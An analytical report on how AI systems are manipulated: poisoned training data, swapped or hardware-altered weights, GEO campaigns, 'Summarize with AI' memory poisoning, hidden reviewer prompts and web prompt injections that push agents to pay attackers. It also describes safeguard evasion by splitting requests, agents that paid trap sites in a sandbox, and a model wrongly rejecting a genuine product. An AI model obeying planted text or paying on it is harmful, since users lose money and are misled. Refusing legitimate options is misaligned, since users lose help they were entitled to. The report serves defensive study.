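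An attacker who corrupts training data as an insider may need months to get a suitable job or recruit someone who has one. He may need little money, since an annotator's account may be enough and the employer pays him for the work. His main risk is that the developer may have a record of who submitted each example.

### Replacing a model's weights

An attacker can replace a model with a version he has altered, instead of influencing what the original learns. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. It gives him very good control over the result, because he can test the altered model for as long as he likes before installing it.

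An intruder who wants to replace a company's model with an altered one needs a copy of the model and write access to the place from which the company loads it. Almost nobody could afford to train a convincing substitute from scratch. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Altering a stolen copy would cost a tiny fraction of that. An intruder who only wants to do damage can edit the weights in place without a copy, but crude edits are easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves rows of zeros, and random changes cause a sudden rise in errors that shows up when engineers compare the model with saved versions.

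A well-made substitute may pass such tests. The simplest defence is a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file that changes if any part of the file does. A company that compares checksums before it loads a model will notice a swap, unless the intruder has also changed the reference checksum.

Tampering with a model's weights is easier against smaller firms that run freely downloadable models on their own servers. The attacker can get a copy of the model legally, so he only has to break into the firm's storage. If the firm never compares its file with the original, the tampering may go undetected until the next update. For the largest developers, Anthropic's (2026) proposal for regulating advanced AI lists malicious modification of weights, along with their theft, as a "critical safety incident".

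### RAND's classes of attacker and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* contains the most widely used estimate of who could break into a leading AI developer. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorts cyber operations into five classes by their resources. The first and weakest class is amateurs with little money, and the second is capable professionals who look for easy targets. The third is a very mixed class that includes organised criminals, terrorists and insiders such as disgruntled employees. The fourth is ordinary operations by capable states, and the fifth is the few operations to which a leading cyber power gives top priority. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can.

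The experts then helped to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 methods of getting closer to a model's weights. The methods range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Some cheap methods are surprisingly powerful, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. According to a press release from RAND (2024), an amateur has a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs the model, while the strongest states have a more than 80% chance. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond the first three classes but feasible for a state.

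The ratings assume an average technology company with basic protection, and a method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if he needs other methods to reach them. The ratings therefore overstate his chance of reaching the weights of a well-defended developer. But RAND warns that the public knows of only some of the methods states use, so the ratings for the most capable attackers may be too low.

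Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs, while one at SL3 should withstand organised criminals and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 specific controls and estimates that a company could introduce them within six to twelve months. SL5 would require something like the purpose-built data centre in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. Such a data centre would have limited connectivity, and its operator couldn't freely change the software.

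RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft, and expressly left out tampering and poisoned training data. Limits on outgoing data, an important part of its advice, make it harder for a thief to move terabytes out of the building unnoticed. They hardly affect an attacker who needs to get a change into the model and keep it there, unless he first has to steal a copy. Restricting access to the weights and watching for disloyal staff work against both kinds of attacker. The levels are a fair guide to who could swap a model, but they have almost no bearing on the cheapest route, since a developer could reach SL5 and still sell an agent that acts on false information in a doctored supplier page.

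The leading laboratories are well short of SL5. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company immediately responded to it. Daily Sabah carries the Reuters account in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Others have openly said much the same as the two anonymous sources, whose accounts would be thin evidence on their own. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, as telling the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and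 against states using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

RAND published its list of controls for SL3 only in late August 2026. By its estimate, a company that started on them immediately would finish between February and August 2027. If the reports are right, a criminal group would struggle to obtain the weights of the best-known models, a determined state might well succeed, and a skilled insider's chances are somewhere in between.

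### Tampering with the hardware

While a model is running, its weights are in the memory of one or more servers. An attacker who can change that memory doesn't need to alter the stored file, and checking the file won't reveal the change.

CNN reported in October 2026 that engineers at Eclypsium, a hardware security company in Portland, had remotely altered a model's weights in a demonstration on a computing platform made by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. In one test, this vastly increased the probability the model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the model advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The change took less than a minute, and nothing alerted the user. Steered answers like these could change a decision, unlike the gibberish in the poisoning experiment.

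Before that minute begins, the attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach either a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that helps run a data centre, or a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely. The operator must also have left certain protections switched off. Eclypsium considers states such as China, Russia and the United States capable of a targeted attack by this method.

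Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. CNN asked two outside specialists to review the findings, and both thought them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, described the attacks as fundamentally the same as any others that exploit direct memory access, which lets a device read and write a computer's memory without going through its processor.

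Eclypsium agrees with Nvidia that protections exist, but says that their effectiveness "depends on how they are configured and used". The open question is how many data centres have switched them on, and neither company gave a figure. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, Eclypsium because it sells hardware security.

Nvidia also advertises its own DPUs, called BlueField, as a safeguard. It claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the security rules these chips enforce, because the chips are isolated from the server they protect. That may be true of an intruder who has taken over the server, but the isolation helps less against the attacker Eclypsium describes, who can start from the DPU itself.

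Attackers could plausibly get in through the management controllers. In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia reports that its security team found 18 vulnerabilities in the software of such controllers and built nine working exploits. The security researcher HD Moore disclosed further flaws in the summer of 2026.

In another method, called Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes an experiment in which flipped bits on an Nvidia A6000 card reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%, which is sabotage that any user would notice. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that in 2026 two research teams used older Nvidia cards to gain full control of the host computer. An attacker with that control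 could, in principle, change weights deliberately rather than rely on whichever bits happen to flip. This second attack works only if a protection called the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is off. It is off by default, though large cloud companies probably turn it on to keep their customers apart.

However the attacker gets in, he must know which of the model's billions of weights to change, so he probably needs a copy of the model to practise on. His changes disappear when the operator reloads the weights from storage. A popular chatbot runs on many servers, so altering the model on one of them affects only the requests that server handles. The method is therefore better suited to misleading a single organisation that has its own servers than to misleading the public.

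### The six routes compared

The ratings in this table are rough estimates. The only measured price is the $60 figure, which Carlini and colleagues calculated for image datasets as they stood in 2022.

| Route | Access needed | Cost and skill | Time to a result | Control over the result | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text for retrieval | A page the system fetches | Tens of dollars; little skill | Hours to weeks | Moderate; the attacker can test and revise | Low, until somebody reads the page |
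| Assistant's memory | Text the assistant reads while it can save notes | Tens of dollars; some skill | Days to weeks | Moderate; lasts until someone deletes the note | Low to moderate; the note stays readable |
| Public training data | Pages a developer will collect | From $60 for 0.01% of an image dataset; some skill | Many months | Low; filters and later training may undo it | Low, but the documents stay on file |
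| Private later-stage data | A job with the developer or a contractor | Modest money; considerable skill | Months | Fairly high | Moderate; records may identify the contributor |
| Model weights | A copy of the model and permission to overwrite it | A professional team or a skilled insider | Months or longer | High; the attacker can test first | High if the company compares checksums, otherwise low |
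| Hardware | The data centre's management network, with protections off | A professional team | Months to get in, then under a minute | High in a demonstration, but only on the altered servers | Low for users, moderate for the operator |

An attacker who wants one order for surgical gloves has no reason to use any route below the first two rows. The more expensive routes make sense against systems that never read the open web, or for someone who wants to influence many decisions through one model. The order of the rows also depends on who is attacking. An annotator who already has an account with a labelling firm may find it cheaper and quicker to poison private data than to get a web page to rank well.

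Poisoning public training data is the worst of the routes compared here for most attackers. It costs little, but the attacker waits longest and has the least control. It best suits a patient attacker who can publish in bulk and doesn't much mind which model is trained on the material.

### How far AI tools lower the skill needed

Since RAND's experts gave their ratings in 2024, AI tools have taken over part of the work that used to require a skilled team. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code agent to attack technology firms and government agencies. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), people did as little as 10% to 20% of the work. If that share held for other operations, five people could do what once took 25 to 50.

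Jason Van der Schyff of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writing in the same collection, attributes the incident to people who knew how to get past the model's restrictions by splitting their activity into small, harmless-looking requests. This was therefore a case of an already capable group getting more done, not of an amateur doing what only a state could do before.

The search for unknown software flaws provides stronger evidence that the threshold is moving. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month of testing, and that the model wrote working exploits on its own. Intelligence services have had to ration such flaws because they were scarce, but anyone with unrestricted use of a model like that would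 have far less need to ration them.

Few attackers had such access at the time, because Anthropic allowed only approved partners to use Mythos. Those partners were using it to repair their software, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, said in June 2026 that small models couldn't yet find security flaws on their own. This may change, since freely downloadable models are improving quickly and users can remove the restrictions on them.

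Exploits are only one part of an intrusion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, argues that AI's help with all the stages of an attack is the greater danger, because it lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected on its own models, so its figures are weak evidence about attackers who use other models.

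AI tools don't help all six routes equally. They probably lower the threshold most for replacing weights and tampering with hardware, because breaking into a developer's storage or a data centre's management network is largely software work. In its account of the Eclypsium demonstration, CNN mentions that AI agents can help with the technical knowledge required. Planting text on a web page never took much skill, and AI tools mainly increase the volume, since a language model can write and test hundreds of versions overnight. They help least with poisoning training data, because an attacker still has to wait for a developer to train a model, and on the private route he also needs a job or an accomplice.

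## Companies and individuals who compete for a favourable AI decision

A seller who wants AI assistants to recommend his product can use the cheapest of these routes, which is to publish text and wait for the assistants to find it. Somebody who searches the web for a kettle sees a page of links and may click on the seventh, but somebody who asks an assistant gets perhaps three names. A seller who isn't among them loses that customer and doesn't know she was looking for a kettle.

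Young companies probably have the most to gain. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites a test with 112 startups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of general questions about that kind of product. Perplexity's figures were 94.3% and 8.29%. These figures all come from a single preprint, but companies would have reason to try to close even a much smaller gap.

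Individuals also compete for favourable decisions. They include job applicants whose CVs a model scores, researchers whose papers a reviewer may give to a chatbot, and advertisers who want to get past an AI reviewer. To test whether he could influence chatbots, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a web page that declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, as Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) recounts. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this subject, so his page had hardly any competition. A kettle maker would have to outdo thousands of other pages.

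### Recommendations planted through "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026 Microsoft described how companies were trying to get lasting recommendations into the memories of other people's AI assistants. It called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

A "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for the summary the visitor expects, the request contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. If the assistant saves that instruction, the company may get an advantage weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and asks a related question.

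The instruction reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. Microsoft says one of its defences is to separate users' instructions from outside content, but this is unlikely to help much unless the assistant treats a prefilled request as outside content.

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found at least 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most prompts contained only an instruction to trust the company, but the most aggressive inserted whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

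A free software package called CiteMET supplies ready-made code for the buttons, and website plug-ins do the same, so none of these companies needed to invent the method. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figures for how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many later recommendations changed. It did show an assistant that had saved such a note, using an imaginary website, but its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is made up. Microsoft also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases nobody could reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

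Thirty-one companies are too few to support Microsoft's suggestion that the technique is "already widespread". But Microsoft looked only at links in emails, and most such buttons are on websites, so it may have missed many. The count is also weak evidence that the method works, because a button costs almost nothing and a marketing department may well install one just in case it does.

### China's trade in GEO

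In China, companies openly sell generative engine optimisation (GEO) as a service. The state broadcaster CCTV investigated them for its annual consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider, at CCTV's request, invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9, whose features included "quantum entanglement sensing". He used a GEO program bought on an ordinary shopping site to produce and distribute fake reviews. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband, and three days later several chatbots were. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that there were just over ten fake articles.

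Like Germain's hot dogs, the Apollo-9 had the advantage that no honest page about it existed. CCTV also staged the test to make a point. The test shows that the chatbots did not check whether a product was real, but it is weaker evidence that a vendor can get chatbots to recommend a mediocre wristband over well-known brands.

Three months of GEO cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project. A seller who earns $50 on each sale would recover the lowest fee with 11 extra sales and the highest with 96. One vendor told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among the top three on any AI platform. Its founder said every business hopes the others won't poison AI but does it itself.

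A GEO executive told Caixin Global that publicly listed companies meet vendors and public-relations firms before publishing their earnings. The vendor checks how chatbots currently answer investors' questions, writes articles that favour the company's version, and places them on sites the chatbots draw on. Vendors charge roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter for this service and promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI system about the earnings will see that version. No outside party appears to have checked whether they achieve this.

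Estimates of the size of the GEO market come from people with an interest in it. The consultancy Analysys, which advises companies to use GEO, valued the Chinese market at 250 million yuan in 2025. Its *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026) forecast 3 billion yuan for 2026, twelve times the 2025 figure. It also described most of the 2025 spending as testing, and warned clients that attempts to deceive AI systems would backfire.

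Consumers have noticed odd recommendations. *《环球时报》记者调查采访GEO服务公司*, by Chen, Yang and Wang, quotes Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who said a typical answer about make-up removers lists four famous brands and one that nobody has heard of, with gushing reviews. She thought it looked like an unlabelled advertisement. A shopper can't tell from the answer alone whether it is one, because an assistant might also list an obscure brand on its merits.

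On 21 April 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about "AI poisoning". The Taiwanese news site UDN summarised it in *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*. The ministry described mass-publishing invented product descriptions, reviews and comparisons, and planting backdoors through fine-tuning, plug-ins or altered interfaces. It also described a supply chain that runs from developing software and registering accounts to posting in bulk and manipulating rankings. It listed harm to consumers, but put the danger that hostile foreign forces might spread political rumours first. It named no companies or cases.

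*Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the ministry had already warned about polluted training data in August 2025. China Media Project sees the 2026 coverage as part of a coordinated campaign that describes a real consumer problem in the Communist Party's language of ideological threats. The warning is therefore good evidence of the ministry's concerns, but the price lists and CCTV's interviews are better evidence of how the trade works.

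### How far planted text moves a ranking

Planted text can affect an answer only if the assistant searches the web, finds the page and then uses it. Martinez writes the chance that an answer cites a particular page as a product of three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(found, if it searches) × P(cited, if found)

Suppose an assistant searches the web for 42% of questions, about the rate one study observed for ChatGPT. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that it finds the seller's page in 5% of those searches and cites the page 40% of the time it finds it. The page then appears in about 0.8% of answers (0.42 × 0.05 × 0.40). If the seller rewrites the page and the citation rate rises to 56%, the page appears in about 1.2% of answers. But if the rewrite also makes the page harder to find, so that it turns up in only 3% of searches, it appears in about 0.7% of answers, less than before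 the rewrite.

Martinez considers SAGEO Arena, a test with about 171,000 documents, crucial because it included the search stage. In that test, rewriting only the main text of pages to attract citations reduced their presence among the first 20 results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%.

GEO vendors often quote a gain of "up to 40%". The figure comes from the 2023 paper that introduced the term, in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 five pages and asked it to answer from them. Adding quotations to a page raised its share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Since the model was given the page, the experiment did not test whether an assistant would find it. A later benchmark, C-SEO Bench, tested 54 combinations of method and subject area and found a significant improvement in three. The gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method.

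Deliberate manipulation of a fixed list works better. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing the descriptions of items, mostly products. The researchers edited 729 items, one at a time, and had language models rank each against up to nine others in ten shuffled orders. In the most effective method, a second language model repeatedly proposed additions and checked how the ranking model responded. This method moved 24% of items to first place on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The average gain across all items was about 1.6 places in a list of ten.

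A seller can raise an item's rank with little access to the ranking model. An all-round rewrite by a language model without access to the ranking model moved 22% of items to first place. Additions computed from the ranking model's own weights moved at most 10% there, perhaps because the attacker didn't know the exact wording of the ranking request. But GPT-4o-mini, the hardest model to influence, moved items by less than one place on average, whatever the method. The results also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. One set of manipulated texts gained more than two places in a list of ten under its inventors' own test script, but less than half a place under Nimase and colleagues' script.

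AI assistants that search the web pose a different problem for the seller, because they compare sources. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) added invented pages to real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They ran six types of attack on 13 models and counted how often the answer recommended the attacker's product. The rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and averaged 13.4%.

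Hidden instructions, the classic form of prompt injection, succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average. Three seemingly independent pages that agreed with each other succeeded in 24.8%, and a set in which a review and a forum post both cited an official-looking source succeeded in 37.2%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of the seemingly independent pages rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three, while extra copies of a single page made little difference. Models have apparently become good at ignoring hidden instructions, but many still treat agreement among unfamiliar web pages as evidence.

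A model that did well in the main test could still fail in another. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the attacker's product in only 0.8% of cases in the main test, but it endorsed a non-existent add-on for an AI agent in 17 cases out of 18 when Chen and colleagues promoted the add-on with three pages that agreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed none of the fakes, but it wrongly rejected a genuine product in eight cases out of ten in a separate test with no attack.

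These success rates assume that the fake pages already rank among the search results, which is the hardest step for a stranger. Forums may offer a shortcut, because an attacker who adds a comment to a page that agents already use does not have to build up a site of his own. *Deep-research agents*, which search repeatedly and write a report, often rely on a few pages written by ordinary users, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). Across 176 questions, sites with user-written content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research.

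There is very little evidence that any of this changes what people buy. In one study that Martinez reviews, visits from ChatGPT to a website with some optimised pages grew 5.7-fold overall, but visits to the untouched pages alone grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. The study estimated that optimisation increased visits by a factor of 1.82, but a check for chance results left that estimate uncertain. Martinez found no technique with a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether pages are found or how users behave.

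Clients of GEO vendors therefore have trouble telling whether they got anything for their money. A fraud that persists is probably profitable for the fraudster, but the growth of GEO suggests only that the vendors profit from it, not that their clients do.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Researchers have tried to win over AI reviewers in much the same way. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 manuscripts on a public preprint server with hidden instructions to give a favourable review. The manuscripts, mostly in computer science, came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white or tiny type that a person would miss but a language model would still read.

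One author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended the hidden text as a way of catching lazy reviewers who used AI. This is hard to accept because the text was an instruction to give praise. An instruction to include an odd word in the review would have revealed the use of AI without improving the paper's chances.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, drew the same distinction that month. It declared hidden requests for a good review to be misconduct, but considered hidden text acceptable if it only served to detect AI use. The requests counted as misconduct even though ICML did not allow reviewers to write reviews with language models. ICML argued that an author who offers a bribe is at fault even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The organisers had found such requests in a handful of papers they had already accepted,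 but did not reject them because the conference was about to begin.

In 2026 ICML itself used that method, putting hidden instructions in the manuscripts it sent to reviewers. It rejected almost 500 papers whose authors had used a language model to review other papers after agreeing not to.

Nikkei, like Microsoft, counted attempts, so its figure doesn't show that any paper was accepted because of its hidden line. The 0.3% success rate in Chen and colleagues' search experiment suggests that plain hidden commands rarely work on recent models, although a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot may be an easier target than a search agent.

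### Disparaging rivals and sabotaging their models

So far, attackers have mostly wanted to promote themselves. This also hurts their rivals, because an AI can recommend only so many options. In the 2023 experiment with five pages, adding references more than doubled the lowest-ranked page's share of the answer and cut the top page's share by 30.3%. In a list of hypothetical harms, Microsoft uses the term "competitor sabotage" for an invoicing service that only promotes itself.

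Disparagement means planting text that makes an AI system describe a rival unfavourably. Caixin Global reports that Chinese companies also use GEO to plant damaging information about competitors, and the Ministry of State Security mentions malicious comparisons, but neither gives a documented example. Nimase et al. and Chen et al. tested only promotion, so their success rates may not apply to disparagement.

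The evidence from ordinary search engines is firmer. *Court allows TM and false advertising claims* (Tushnet, 2026) discusses a dispute between American companies that arrange vehicle transport. The plaintiffs accuse a competitor of disparaging them through "toxic backlinks", links from other websites that damage a business's standing in search results. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois let their trademark and false-advertising claims proceed but dismissed their unfair-competition claims. The court has not yet decided whether the accusations are true. If such claims succeed, a company that plants lies about a rival for AI assistants to read would probably face similar claims.

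There is even less evidence that companies sabotage their competitors' own models. According to UDN, the ministry asserts that companies often use data poisoning in vicious commercial competition, but it gives no example. The best-known sabotage of a company's model training took place in 2024 at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and the saboteur was one of its own interns. Companies may still have sabotaged competitors' models without the victims noticing or disclosing it.

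Companies also have less incentive to sabotage a competitor than to promote themselves. Suppose five companies of equal size share a market, and one secretly ruins another's recommendation model, so that the victim loses customers and $1 million in profit. If the other four gain equally, the saboteur gets $250,000 at most, but bears the whole cost and all the legal risk. If it had spent the same effort on promoting itself, it would have kept the entire gain. Sabotage makes more sense in a market with only two serious competitors, where nearly all the customers who leave one will go to the other.

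Disparaging a rival has the same problem, but it costs no more than promotion and requires no access to the rival's systems. This is probably why vendors already list prices for disparagement but not for sabotage.

### Where marketing ends

GEO vendors and their clients can reasonably defend the practice. Every product page aims to persuade. In a large controlled experiment, clear prices and recent dates made models somewhat more likely to cite a page, and these details also help human readers. Small companies can't rely on fame to get into an assistant's answer. Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotional text may penalise small publishers who describe their products honestly. A company that abstains while its competitors optimise will lose customers to them.

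Critics reply that people can normally recognize an advertisement. Chen and colleagues argue that GEO has the persistence and repetition of advertising without the usual cue that somebody is targeting them. A shopper who asks an assistant for advice believes that it is weighing the evidence on her behalf. Similarly, a visitor who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button wants a summary, and the company behind the button added the rest of the request because she wouldn't have asked for it. The company could respond that she chose to click and could have read the full request.

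Martinez proposes four tests. The facts must stay true, the statistics and reviews must be genuine, the text must inform the reader without giving the model hidden commands, and the seller must disclose their commercial interest and not invent faults in competitors. A reorganised product page passes all four. The Apollo-9 campaign fails because its reviews were fake, and the summary buttons and doctored manuscripts fail because they contain hidden commands.

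The earnings campaigns are harder to judge. A vendor's articles could all be accurate, but publishing them under a dozen names would give the false impression that a dozen independent writers agree. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this impression misleads models most easily.

Automated filters can't yet make this distinction. Nimase and colleagues asked a language model to spot text meant to influence a ranking, and set it to flag no more than 6% of untouched descriptions. It flagged only 31% of the all-round rewrites and missed over 90% of those that had pushed an item into first place. These rewrites read like ordinary sales copy, which some of them may have been.

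Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that Google, the search company with the most power over these practices, now mentions attempts to manipulate AI responses in its spam policy. Google says the wording only clarifies what it already enforced, according to Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. The policy covers only Google's own search engine, but the penalty can still hurt because a page that drops out of Google also loses many human visitors.

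Google's power to set such rules is in dispute. Since 2024 it has acted against third-party content that appears on a trusted website only to benefit from that site's reputation. In August 2026, after discussions with the European Commission, it changed how it enforces this policy in the European Economic Area. In its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google complains that applying the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, too broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its search results.

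Lawyers in China disagree about whether existing law is enough to deal with GEO abuse. Zhao Binghao, a law professor quoted by Caixin Global, says that legislators wrote the advertising and competition laws for traditional media and that liability and penalties for GEO abuse remain unsettled, so he wants new legislation soon. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) argues that courts can apply the present rules on false publicity, advertising labels and unfair competition, and proposes judging each practice by its truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. The courts have had little opportunity to settle the question. The Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) reports on a related dispute over AI-written recommendation posts, but that case doesn't concern the manipulation of an assistant's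 answers. It also mentions a campaign by the internet regulator against accounts that use AI to simulate real users and post in bulk.

A victim may have a better chance suing the company that runs the AI system. In June 2026 a Munich court ruled that Google can be directly liable for incorrect answers its AI generates (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The judges treated an AI summary as Google's own content, unlike a list of links. If other courts apply this reasoning to planted falsehoods, a company smeared by an AI answer could claim damages without identifying the competitor responsible, and Google would have a financial reason to look for the planted pages itself.

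## Criminal groups that target payments and automated checks

A criminal who gets an AI agent to send him a stranger's money can't claim that he was only advertising, as a seller who manipulates a shopping assistant can. He therefore has to take sums too small for anyone to pursue, or disappear quickly.

Criminals can profit from other people's AI systems by getting an agent to hand over money, or a password or access key that leads to money. They can also get an automated check to approve something it should block, such as a payment with a stolen card, a false identity or an advertisement for a scam. Attacks on agents usually cost the agent's user money, while attacks on automated checks often harm people who don't know the check exists, such as shoppers who buy from the scam advertiser.

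### Hidden instructions on the public web

Several security teams have searched the web for text meant to give orders to AI systems. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. The search produced many false alarms because articles about prompt injection are full of examples of it. Software first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases, Google's Gemini model then assessed whether the text looked out of place, and people reviewed the remaining pages.

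Little of it looked like organised crime. The researchers found pranks, helpful notes for AI summarisers, promotions for businesses and traps for AI crawlers, including a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files, but Google thought most of their owners were experimenting or joking. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Payment fraud isn't among the categories it lists.

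Malicious cases nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. However, Google gives no absolute number, and a 32% rise from a handful of cases would mean little. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more capable and attackers have begun to automate their work.

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The report describes twelve cases besides an advertising scam. Four looked like attempted theft, with attackers trying to make an agent pay for a subscription, make a donation, buy a $45 pair of running shoes or transfer $5,000. Others were closer to mischief, such as a page that told AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

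Across all of Unit 42's detections, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by deleting data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%), so unauthorised payments made up at most 9.5%. These shares roughly match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, so the sample may have been small.

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes prompt injections that his team at the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists their aims, which include stealing an access key, deleting files and finding clients for a consultant. One page gives exact directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani takes this precision as a sign that the page's maker wanted immediate payment and wasn't just testing. He may be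 right, but a prankster could be equally precise. PayPal can also freeze an account, so a careful thief would be more likely to ask for cryptocurrency.

The companies' lists overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the number of attackers. SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions* names the website behind Forcepoint's $5,000 page, and Unit 42 had found the same website. The running-shoe site also appears in research by a third company, Zscaler. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspects organised tooling.

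These searches probably miss the more effective attacks. Google and Forcepoint looked for stock phrases, such as those that tell a model to ignore its instructions. That method would miss invented pages that support each other's claims, which worked far better than hidden instructions in the search experiment by Chen, Ren and colleagues. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and may miss pages that no other page links to. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tries to cover these unlinked pages by combining part of the October 2025 archive with 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Each snapshot had at least one possible sign of prompt injection.

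### Trap pages that ask for three dollars

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examines a site designed to take money from agents that help programmers. The site poses as the manual for a Python library (a package of ready-made code), and its maker filled it with keywords to rank well in searches. According to the site, buying a $3 licence key, by card or in cryptocurrency, will fix an error. Anyone who pays in cryptocurrency gets a fake key. Human visitors see the same offer, so the fraudster can also profit from careless programmers.

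The same fraudster's account on the code-sharing site GitHub has ten repositories that link to similar sites. Some request small payments from agents, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the low prices may be deliberate, because small payments are less likely to set off fraud alerts and fit within most agents' spending limits.

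Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and tested it on the site with 26 language models, with no real money at stake. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The results only show what some models did in a sandbox without a spending limit, though Zscaler calls them evidence of "measurable real-world impact".

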